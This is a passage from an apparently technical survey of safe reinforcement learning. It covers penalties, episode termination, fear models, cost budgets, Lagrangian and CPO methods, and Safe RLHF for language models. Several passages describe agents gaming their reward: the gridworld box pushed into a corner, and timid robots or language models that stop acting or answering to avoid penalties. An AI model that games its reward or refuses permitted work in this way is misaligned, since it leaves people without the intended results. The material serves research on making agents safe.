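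*The Oversight Game* (2025) proves a similar result for an agent that can give up some reward to ask a person for oversight. It needs the extra assumption that every unsafe policy has a discounted probability of violation of at least some $\eta > 0$. If oversight reduces the reward by at most $c$ per step, the penalty has to exceed $c/((1-\gamma)\eta)$, which is 10,000 when $c = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.01$. The assumption rules out policies that take a dangerous action only very rarely, which are the hardest to discourage with a penalty.

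### When a small risk is allowed

In many tasks, no policy can rule out failure, so the designer allows a small risk. An example in Massiani and colleagues' first paper shows that a fixed penalty is poorly suited to allowing a small risk. An agent takes a risky action with probability $\theta$. The discount rate is 0.1, and both the agent's return and its discounted risk of failure are $0.1\theta$. If the designer allows a risk of 0.01, the best policy takes the action with probability 0.1.

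With a penalty $p$ in place of the limit, the agent maximises

$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1p).$$

The best choice is to take the risky action every time if $p$ is below 10, and never to take it if $p$ is above 10. At exactly 10, the expression is zero for every $\theta$. A policy that always fails, one that never fails and one that takes the permitted risk then all score the same, so maximising the score does not favour the right one. The permitted risk does not appear in the expression.

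*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) avoids part of this problem. It adds the agent's accumulated cost to the state and penalises the agent only in runs where the total exceeds the budget. Because the agent can see how much of its budget is left, it can take risks early and become careful later.

They proved that a large enough penalty weight then keeps the agent within a limit on expected cost, or within a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget. For the second kind of limit, let $D$ be the difference between the best return with no limit and the best return when no run may exceed the budget. The guarantee holds if the weight is at least $D$ divided by the product of the budget and the allowed probability. If $D$ is 10, the budget is 5 and the allowed probability is 0.05, a weight of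 40 is enough. The agent's return may still be lower than the limit would allow. In an unknown environment nobody knows $D$, so their algorithm starts with a high weight and multiplies it by 0.95 whenever recent runs have all stayed within budget. Other methods also adjust the weight during training, usually with a cost signal separate from the reward.

### Timid agents and unstable estimates

Although the theory allows any penalty above the threshold, a very large one often produces an agent that does nothing useful. *Trajectory First* (2025) greatly increased the collision penalty for a simulated robot that had to press a button. Policies trained with an existing method called Domino learned to avoid touching the button, and their final returns were close to zero. In Massiani and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a one-legged hopping robot received a penalty of 500 for falling over. At high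 temperatures, some of the agents learned to stand still, which was safe but not the intended behaviour.

An agent can become timid early in training and stay that way. If it fails often at first, it collects many heavy penalties and may then avoid large parts of the environment before it has learned to act competently there. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) found that agents struggled to overcome this early bias when the limit on failures was strict. Resetting an agent to let it start afresh led to significantly more failures during training.

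A larger penalty does not reliably produce a wider safety margin either. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trained agents to steer past pillars and raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, with ten training runs at each of the higher values. The distance the agents kept from the pillars changed only partially, and not in every run. A reward term based on an artificial potential field, which pushes the agent away from an obstacle before contact, produced a margin in all runs. The difference makes sense because a collision penalty gives an agent that passes a millimetre from a pillar no reason to move further away.

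Large penalties also cause numerical problems in practice. A neural network that must represent both ordinary rewards of about 1 and occasional penalties of 400,000 will make large errors on the small values, and one failure in a batch of training data can change the whole network. Massiani and colleagues warn of such instabilities in both papers and suggest choosing the smallest sufficient penalty.

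Researchers have met the same problems when training language models to decline questions when their confidence is too low. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a model receives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer, and $-c/(1-c)$ for a wrong answer, where $c$ is the confidence target. Answering is then worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right is above $c$. The penalty is 1 at a target of 50 per cent and 99 at a target of 99 per cent, and it grows without limit as the target approaches 100 per cent. Questions with high targets therefore dominated the training and destabilised it. Multiplying all three rewards by $1-c$ keeps the penalty below 1 and does not change when the model should answer, because the ratio between the rewards stays the same.

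*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes how training with an error penalty can produce a system that never answers. In one of its simulations, the best policy would have answered 46.9 per cent of the questions, but the trained policy answered none. An alternative in which the system reports its confidence, but does not choose whether to answer, achieved 97 per cent of the best possible score.

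### Ending the episode at failure

A designer can also stop the episode when the agent fails, instead of choosing a large penalty. The agent then loses all the reward it could still have earned. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) turned this old training trick into a general method. The method ends an episode as soon as the agent's total cost exceeds its budget, and then gives a final reward. If this final reward is low enough, the best policy in the shortened task is also the best policy that respects the budget in the original one.

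The condition on the final reward matters because ending the episode punishes the agent only if it would otherwise have gone on to earn positive reward. On a cliff grid where the agent loses a point at every step, ending the episode spares it further losses. Designers of walking robots therefore often keep rewards positive. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trained a four-legged robot to cross obstacles, added a bonus of 0.5 for every step survived and raised any negative total to zero.

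Stopping early also spares the agent from learning how to behave after a failure. For tasks with deterministic transitions, Sun and colleagues showed that if half of the states are forbidden, stopping early roughly halves the best worst-case guarantee on regret. But the agent also sees little of the environment. When almost every random walk soon hits something forbidden, most of the agent's experience comes from around its starting point. To help the agent generalise, Sun and colleagues gave it a second network that summarises its most recent steps.

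They tested this in a maze with lava, where the agent received 30 points for each step spent at the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. Their agent succeeded in 10 out of 10 cases in an easy maze and 8 out of 10 in a hard one. TD3, the standard algorithm they built on, succeeded in 2 out of 10 in both. Two algorithms with separate cost budgets succeeded in 4 and 3 cases in the easy maze, and 0 and 1 in the hard one. The number of cases is small, and part of the improvement came from the second network. On three simulated walking tasks, however, neither TD3 nor their version learned to walk unless a fall ended the episode.

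The agent still fails during training, though at most once per episode in tasks where any failure ends the episode. Somebody has to reset the agent after each failure, which may be impossible outside a simulator.

Ending the episode for every small violation can be too harsh. *CaT* (2024), a method for legged robots, instead cuts off the agent's future rewards with a probability that increases with the violation's severity, while the robot keeps moving. If future rewards total 10 points and the probability is 0.2, the agent loses 2 points on average. SoloParkour uses the same method and raises the probability for less important rules during training, so that the robot can first discover agile movements. The approach is still in use, and *LoComposition* (2026) reports that other researchers have extended it to off-policy learning and tested it on a simulated humanoid with muscles.

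When a crash does little damage, treating it as the end of the episode overstates the harm. *ReBound* (2026), a method for fast driving, lets the agent count the rewards it will earn after it recovers. The agent then loses only the time it takes to recover from a collision, so the estimated value falls only slightly near an obstacle. This method would be a poor choice for a car that shares the road with people.

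### Intrinsic fear

Even a well-chosen penalty can stop working if the agent forgets it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, described how this happens in a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. A DQN usually trains on a store of recent experience. As the agent improves, it stops crashing, and the old crashes eventually drop out of the store. The network then no longer trains on any crashes, so its policy can drift until the agent crashes again. A larger penalty does not help, because the network forgets large penalties too. The table on the cliff grid does not have this problem, since an entry changes only when the agent repeats the move.

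Their remedy is a second network, the *fear model*, that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm puts the last $k$ states before it into a permanent danger list and the earlier ones into a safe list. It trains the fear model on equal numbers from both lists, so catastrophes never become rare in its training data. The new estimate for a move that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

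$$r + \max_{a} Q(s', a) - \lambda F(s')$$

where $F(s')$ is the estimated danger and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty now begins before the failure, as Massiani and colleagues would later recommend.

Lipton and colleagues proved that this penalty reduces the average reward only slightly if a good policy seldom goes near danger. The reduction is at most $\lambda\epsilon$ if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and an optimal policy is in the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$. At $\lambda = 40$, the loss is at most 0.04 if $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, but it could be 0.4 if $\epsilon$ is one in a hundred. The designer therefore has to know something about how a good policy behaves, because some systems, such as surgical robots, have to work close to danger all the time.

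In a small test called *Adventure Seeker*, a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but dies if it goes over the top. An ordinary DQN learned to stay on the hill but, with more training, went back to walking off it. With a danger zone of five steps and $\lambda = 40$, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a short danger zone failed in some runs because the fear model warned exactly five moves before the catastrophe, when the pole was already beyond saving. It therefore marked only states outside the viability kernel. A zone of 20 steps worked much better.

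Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher in all three Atari games tested, and in *Asteroids* they also lost fewer lives. In *Seaquest* they lost lives about as often as without it, possibly because the points they gained outweighed the lives lost. Storing the catastrophes and replaying them more often, without a danger zone, did not improve on the ordinary DQN.

An agent with intrinsic fear still has to fail before it has anything to learn from. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to supply the fear in advance. They trained a memory network on 38 short image sequences that approached a danger and 38 that did not. The agent then had to reach a goal along a pavement, in a simulation where stepping into the road ended the episode without penalty. The agent received a negative reward whenever its recent steps resembled the dangerous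 examples closely enough.

Episodes could last up to 150 steps. They lasted 115 on average without fear, 129 with a low threshold for the resemblance, 135 with a medium one and 108 with a high one. No version reached the goal more than occasionally. Average rewards from the task were at most 0.001, whereas a method that began with a known good policy had scored 0.769. With an earlier design, which compared single images, episodes lasted only 61 steps, because the agent constantly received a small negative reward and walking into the road became its best option.

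### Penalties from estimated violation

If the agent is penalised only for collisions, it learns nothing about the states around each one, so it may have to hit the same wall from many angles. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) uses the robot's size and speed to estimate the region around a collision in which the same action, such as driving forward at a certain speed, would also cause one. Like the smoothness assumptions discussed earlier, this lets the agent draw conclusions about states it has not visited.

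When the robot enters such a region, the algorithm samples states from it and checks which action the current policy would take in each. If the policy would drive forward in 30 of 100 sampled states, the estimated violation is 0.3, and the algorithm subtracts it from the reward. These checks don't move the robot, so they cause no further collisions. An exact calculation over the whole region would take too long to repeat during training, but the sampled estimate came very close to it. After a collision the designer had not foreseen, the algorithm adds a new region of fixed size around where it happened.

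Marchesini and colleagues tested the method on standard simulated movement tasks and on simulated wheeled robots that had to find a target without a map, using 11 laser readings. Agents with this penalty entered far fewer unsafe states, both during and after training, than agents with a plain collision penalty, and they still earned good returns. However, the designer has to supply the original regions, which is difficult when a machine's dynamics are unknown. The team had not yet tried the method with camera images. They claim no guarantee for the trained policy and check it afterwards with a separate verification program.

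## Giving harm its own budget

A designer who sets a penalty for each failure finds out only after training how many failures the agent still causes. With a cost budget, the designer chooses how much harm is acceptable and the algorithm works out the penalty. This requires the environment to return two numbers after each action, a reward and a separate *cost*, which might be 1 whenever a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise.

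### Constrained Markov decision processes

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions $C_1, \ldots, C_m$ and a limit $d_i$ on each. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the expected cost of a policy $\pi$ in the same way as its expected return $J(\pi)$, with costs in place of rewards:

$$J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\big]$$

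Here $c_t$ is the cost that $C_i$ assigns to step $t$. The problem is then to find

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

A policy that respects every limit is *feasible*. Most experiments use a single cost, with the limit $J_C(\pi) \le d$.

This formulation works in the earlier example, where fixed penalties failed when a small risk was permitted. It works because the CMDP's only solution is the policy that takes exactly the permitted risk.

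Discounting applies to costs as well as rewards, so an agent can do a lot of harm late in a task and still stay within a small budget. For tasks of fixed length, researchers can limit the undiscounted total cost instead.

When the transition probabilities are known and there are few enough states, linear programming finds an optimal policy directly. In an unknown environment, the agent has to estimate both total reward and total harm from experience. As with a penalty, the designer needs no model of the environment, but the agent learns which actions are harmful only by taking them.

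### Letting the algorithm set the price

The usual approach is the *Lagrangian method*, which combines the return and the cost into one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

The weight $\lambda \ge 0$, called the multiplier, sets how much each unit of cost lowers the expression. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes this expression and the multiplier that minimizes it. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, so raising $\lambda$ lowers the expression. If the policy is under budget, the minimizing multiplier is zero.

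In practice, the algorithm repeats a short cycle. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, measures their average cost, adjusts the multiplier, and then improves the policy a little at the new price. The rule for the multiplier is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose the budget is 25, the last batch cost 60 on average and the step size is 0.01. The multiplier then rises by $0.01 \times 35 = 0.35$. If it was 0.50 before, it is now 0.85, so avoiding one unit of cost is worth giving up 0.85 points of reward. If the next batch costs only 15, the multiplier falls by 0.10.

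This rule's weakness is that the multiplier reacts late. Suppose that a multiplier of 1 would hold the cost at exactly 25, and that the multiplier starts at 0. As the policy slowly responds, the batch costs are 60, 60, 55, 45, 35 and finally 25. By then the multiplier has reached 1.30, which is 30 per cent too high, so the policy keeps cutting cost. The multiplier falls only while the cost is below 25. When the cost climbs back to 25, the multiplier is too low and the cost overshoots again.

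Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this in terms of control engineering. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so the rule is a form of *integral control*. A badly tuned integral controller typically lags a quarter of a cycle behind what it controls. They saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the environments they tried in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots have to reach goals without touching hazards.

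The right weight also changes as the agent becomes more capable. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. Under the Lagrangian method, it kept roughly to the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its safety violations then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler agent within its limit but greatly reduced its reward. A high starting value may not help for long, because the multiplier can fall before the agent learns a more dangerous skill.

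Proofs that the method converges have relied on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the multiplier takes full effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against confusing the method with a hard safety filter.

### A multiplier that reacts sooner

Stooke and colleagues replaced the running total with a *PID controller*, a standard device in engineering whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. Their multiplier is

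$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the present excess over the budget, $I$ is the running total of past excesses, and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three coefficients. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the original method.

Suppose the running total contributes 0.85, the cost has just risen from 50 to 60, and the budget is still 25. With $K_P = 0.02$ and $K_D = 0.05$, the proportional term adds 0.70 and the derivative term adds 0.50, for a weight of 2.05. Both terms drop to zero as soon as the cost falls to 25, whereas the running total takes many updates to shrink. If the cost drops to 15, the proportional term immediately lowers the weight by 0.20, which limits the undershoot.

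On a simulated four-legged robot, the proportional term damped the oscillations and the derivative term removed the overshoot. A much larger step size also stopped the oscillations under the original rule, but the weight then swung between extremes and the robot received less reward.

The right weight also depends on the units of the reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the weight must be too. Stooke and colleagues therefore scaled the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. In one navigation task, training was then nearly the same whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. The controller still relies on measured costs, so its derivative term can react before the average cost exceeds the budget, but only after the agent has done some harm.

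### Checking the budget at every update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), Achiam and colleagues' own algorithm, does without a slowly changing multiplier. It uses data from the current policy $\pi_k$ to predict the cost of similar policies, and then chooses the most rewarding one whose predicted cost is within the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d \quad \text{and} \quad D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

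The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the extra return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following the current policy there, and $A_C$ is the extra cost. $D$ measures how differently the two policies choose actions. The limit $\delta$ keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the data come from states the old policy visited and would be a poor guide to a very different policy. CPO computes the multiplier from scratch each time it solves this problem.

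Achiam and colleagues proved that if CPO solves the problem exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. The bound is very loose when the discount rate is close to 1. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy at all can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules out nothing. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the permitted excess is about 1.3.

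The guarantee also assumes a starting policy that already meets the limit, which requires substantial prior knowledge. In practice, CPO solves only an approximate version of the problem and shortens any step that appears to break the limit. If the policy is already so far over the limit that no small step can fix it, CPO ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. To add a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues included in the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. In the two simplest tasks, CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit during training. The limit applied to the average cost, so individual runs could still exceed it.

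In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) attribute CPO's remaining violations to three sources: sampling a limited number of episodes, approximating the problem, and approximating further to avoid inverting a very large matrix. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, first finds the best new policy, ignoring whether the neural network can represent it, and then trains the network towards that policy. This removes the last two sources of error. The sampling error remains, and FOCOPS goes back to adjusting its multiplier gradually.

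### Penalties built around the budget

Other methods put the budget inside a penalty function. P3O, for example, subtracts a penalty proportional to any predicted cost over the budget, and nothing when the cost is within it. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that such penalties begin only after a violation, which makes training unstable near the limit. IPO uses a logarithmic barrier that already grows as the cost approaches the limit from below, although they make the same objection to it. Stooke and colleagues note that such a barrier typically needs to start from a policy that is within the budget.

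Hazra and colleagues' alternative, IP3O, gives the agent a small bonus for staying within the budget, and the bonus turns smoothly into a penalty beyond it. If $x$ is the predicted cost minus the budget, IP3O subtracts $\eta f(x)$ from the objective, where

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a predicted cost 0.5 below the budget gives $f(x) = -0.32$, and $f(x)$ never goes below −0.5 however far the cost falls. Because this bonus levels off, the agent gains almost nothing from extreme caution. If the bonus kept growing, a robot could learn to stay safe by never attempting its task.

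According to their main theorem, this objective has the same solution as the constrained problem if $\eta$ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. As with the threshold for a fixed penalty, nobody knows $\lambda^*$ in advance in an unknown environment. The equivalence is only approximate. At the limit, one more unit of cost raises the agent's reward by $\lambda^*$ and lowers its bonus by $\eta$. If $\eta$ is larger, the best policy therefore keeps cost below the limit by roughly $\alpha \ln(\eta/\lambda^*)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\eta$ twice $\lambda^*$, the margin is about 0.35.

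Keeping the cost slightly below the limit is safer, and $\alpha$ controls the size of this margin. In tests where simulated robots had to run fast under a speed restriction, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 kept the cost within the limit, while 0.1 brought higher rewards but frequent violations. The designer therefore still has to tune $\alpha$, even though the budget is explicit.

No single approach has replaced the others. *CSPO* (2026) groups related algorithms into primal-dual methods (including the Lagrangian method), augmented Lagrangian methods, penalty methods, and second-order trust-region methods such as CPO.

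### Average, episode and step

All these methods limit the average cost over many episodes. Designers may really want to limit the cost of each episode, or the cost of every single step. Consider three robots that share a building with people:

- Robot A usually causes no cost, but in one episode in twenty it pushes against somebody for 500 steps, at a cost of 1 per step.
- Robot B has one hard collision in every episode, at a cost of 25.
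- Robot C brushes against the furniture 25 times in every episode, at a cost of 1 each time.

| Robot | Average of at most 25 | At most 25 in every episode | At most 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | Broken | Met |
| B | Met | Met | Broken |
| C | Met | Met | Met |

A CMDP with an average budget of 25 treats the three robots as equally safe. Robot A's bad episodes cost twenty times the budget, but its harmless ones keep the average within it. The three kinds of limit are equivalent only when the limit is zero and costs cannot be negative, because an average of zero then requires every cost to be zero.

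Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, found something similar to Robot A in an environment with no randomness in its transitions. The task was to balance a simulated double pendulum, and they designed it so that doing well tended to incur safety costs. CPO and a Lagrangian method both met the average limit by concentrating on the task from some starting positions and on safety from others. The cost therefore varied widely between runs, and some runs resembled those of an algorithm with no limit.

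Their remedy is to tell the agent how much of its budget is left. Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") adds a number $z$ to the state, which starts at the budget $d$ and changes after each step by the rule

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - C(s_t, a_t)}{\gamma}$$

Without discounting, an agent with a budget of 40 that incurs costs of 10 and 15 has 15 left. Once the remaining budget $z$ falls below zero, the agent receives a large penalty $n$ instead of the usual reward at every further step. The agent can then learn to become more careful as its budget runs down, as in Jiang and colleagues' later method. Since only the environment changes, any ordinary learning algorithm will work.

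If the penalty is infinite and some policy can always avoid it, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1. In practice, the penalty has to be finite. Sootla and colleagues used 200 for the double pendulum and found that values of 10,000 and above led to more runs with unusually high costs, probably because of numerical problems. When they kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget from the agent, the agent became too cautious, left much of the budget unused and did far worse at the task.

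The same policy can also work with different budgets. A policy trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 or 80 as policies trained for those budgets, though a few runs went over the limit. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 made the agent more reliable.

On a pendulum task, no test run exceeded the budget. Sootla and colleagues describe these policies as safe with probability 1, but they tested five policies on 100 runs each, and 500 runs without a violation are consistent with a failure rate of about 0.6 per cent. On the more complex Safety Gym tasks, a few runs exceeded the budget. Sootla and colleagues also tried limiting the average harm in the worst 1 per cent of runs (*conditional value at risk*), but a significant number of runs still exceeded the budget.

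Sauté RL gives no protection during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that changing the starting budget on a schedule can reduce violations while the agent learns. One of its two algorithms sets the schedule with a controller much like the one Stooke and colleagues used for the multiplier.

### Whether one reward could do the same work

The Lagrangian method trains its policy on a single number, the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. Even a designer who knew the right $\lambda$ could still need the budget. Under standard conditions, the best value of the Lagrangian at the right multipliers equals the best return within the limits, but the two problems can have different best policies.

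*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference with a monitoring task. An agent moves between three places, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it must go to one of the other two. From $R_1$ or $R_2$ it can either stay or go back to $R_0$. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and as much time as possible in $R_0$. Tossing a coin between the two available moves solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

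No fixed weighting of the three places in a single reward makes the right policy better than all the wrong ones. Suppose the agent receives 1 for each step in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ for each step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in $R_2$. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to $R_0$ as often as possible, which is half the time, and this leaves too little time for at least one of the other places. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and is the larger weight, the best policy stays in $R_1$ forever. The same applies to $\lambda_2$ and $R_2$. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy gives the same total reward, including one that never visits $R_2$.

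A Lagrangian method never settles on one policy for this task. It raises the weight for whichever place the agent has neglected, the agent moves there and stays, and the weight falls again. Over a long run the agent spends a third of its time in each place, but the policy at any one moment is wrong, so keeping the last policy when training stops would fail.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore make the multipliers part of the state. They train one policy for all values of the multipliers and keep updating the multipliers after training, while the agent is running. The multipliers then record how far behind the agent is on each requirement. Under some technical assumptions, if some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, the long-run averages meet them with probability 1. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions, and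 it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

This works well for monitoring, where a late visit can make up for an earlier absence. But a harm budget met this way could allow long periods of excessive harm followed by long periods of caution. In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) instead meet average requirements by picking one policy at random from a set at the start of each episode. Applied to harm, this method could produce the same pattern as Robot A, with a policy that causes 500 units of harm chosen one time in twenty and a harmless policy chosen the rest of the time.

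The broader claim that a single reward is always enough is known as the *reward hypothesis*. In Richard Sutton's formulation, all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *prospects*, which are probability distributions over possible histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step, together with a discount that may also depend on that step, can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

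- *Completeness*: any two prospects are comparable, even if the verdict is that they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
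- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

Bowling and colleagues show that constrained problems can violate independence and continuity. Suppose the average cost must be at most 25. Prospect A has a cost of 20 and a reward of 5, and prospect B has a cost of 40 and a reward of 10. A is better because B is over budget. Mixing each half and half with a prospect that has no cost and no reward halves its cost and reward. The mixture with A has a cost of 10 and a reward of 2.5, and the mixture with B has a cost of 20 and a reward of 5. Both are within budget, so the mixture with B is better, and this reversal violates independence.

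A harm budget violates continuity, which requires some mixture of the best and worst prospects to be exactly as good as the middling one. Suppose the best prospect uses the whole budget, the middling one stays within it, and the worst exceeds it. Mixing even a tiny amount of the worst into the best breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than the middling prospect. With none mixed in, the best prospect is better than the middling one, so no mixture is equally good.

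For safety, the failure of independence counts more against average budgets than against the axioms, although one could also conclude that the axioms are too narrow to cover sensible goals. Prospect B became acceptable only because harmless episodes lowered its average harm.

A limit on each episode is easier to express as a reward than a limit on the average, which a single reward cannot in general express. Once the remaining budget is part of the state, Sauté RL with a finite penalty is an ordinary problem with one reward. A large enough penalty can make violations rare, but this only approximates the limit. An absolute ban would still break continuity, because no chance of a violation would be small enough to accept.

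Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it is hard. On the running task, Achiam and colleagues found that a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. Designers usually find it easier to say how many collisions are tolerable than to guess which penalty will produce that many.

### Budgets for language models

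Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This single score has to combine helpfulness with harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer.

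*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness from harmlessness. Annotators first label each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a *cost model*, which should give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

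Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(\text{answer})\big] + d \le 0$$

Here $d$ is a margin that makes the limit stricter, not the budget itself. Training alternates between updating the language model and the multiplier, as it does for a robot.

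Because costs can be negative, harmless answers can offset harmful ones in the average. Nine answers with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of 20 average −0.7, which satisfies the limit even with a margin of 0.5. This makes the averaging problem worse than it was for Robot A, whose harmless episodes could dilute the harm but not cancel it.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, with three rounds of the method. From the second round, researchers tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training set. Human evaluators judged the final model significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original. *BeaverTails* (2023) also reports lower costs on prompts meant to provoke harm after such training, although a learned cost model did the scoring. Here, prior knowledge about harm comes mainly from people's judgements, and the limit is only as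 good as the cost model's predictions of those judgements.

Later work still separates reward from cost but enforces the limit differently. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text. It updates the logarithm of the multiplier, so the multiplier can become very small but never reaches zero. It also divides the training objective by $1 + \lambda$, as Stooke and colleagues did for robots, to stop a large multiplier from causing excessively large updates. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

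*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a safety test after training, based on an upper confidence bound on the cost. In experiments on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability. Such a test accounts for the limited number of sampled answers, but it cannot detect errors in the cost model.

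*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two further successors and adds its own, LARA. SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, without a reinforcement learning stage. LARA leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates an answer. RAD (2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a condition on the whole distribution of costs, so a few very harmful answers can count against a model even if the average is low.

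## What benchmark comparisons of penalties and budgets have found

Researchers usually test a new penalty or budget on tasks they chose themselves, so different teams' results are hard to compare. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with agreed scoring. The standard benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning all run in simulation. In an early comparison on one of them, a simple Lagrangian method surprised the benchmark's designers by keeping to its budget much better than CPO, even though CPO comes with a guarantee.

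### Small grids with a hidden score

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of grids, none larger than ten cells by ten, to illustrate eight safety problems. The agent typically loses 1 point per step, gains 50 for reaching a goal, and has at most 100 steps. Each grid also has a *performance function*, a second score that the agent never receives and that measures what the designers wanted. If the two scores are identical, the grid poses a *robustness problem*. If they differ, it poses a *specification problem*, because the reward leaves out something that matters.

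In one grid, a box blocks the direct path to the goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which still uses five of the grids, reports the scores for two routes. Pushing the box straight down takes the agent to the goal in five steps for a reward of 45, but leaves the box stuck in a corner. The performance function subtracts 10 for this, leaving 35. Pushing the box sideways takes two more steps and scores 43 on both measures. The better an agent is at maximising its reward, the more reliably it will push the box into the corner.

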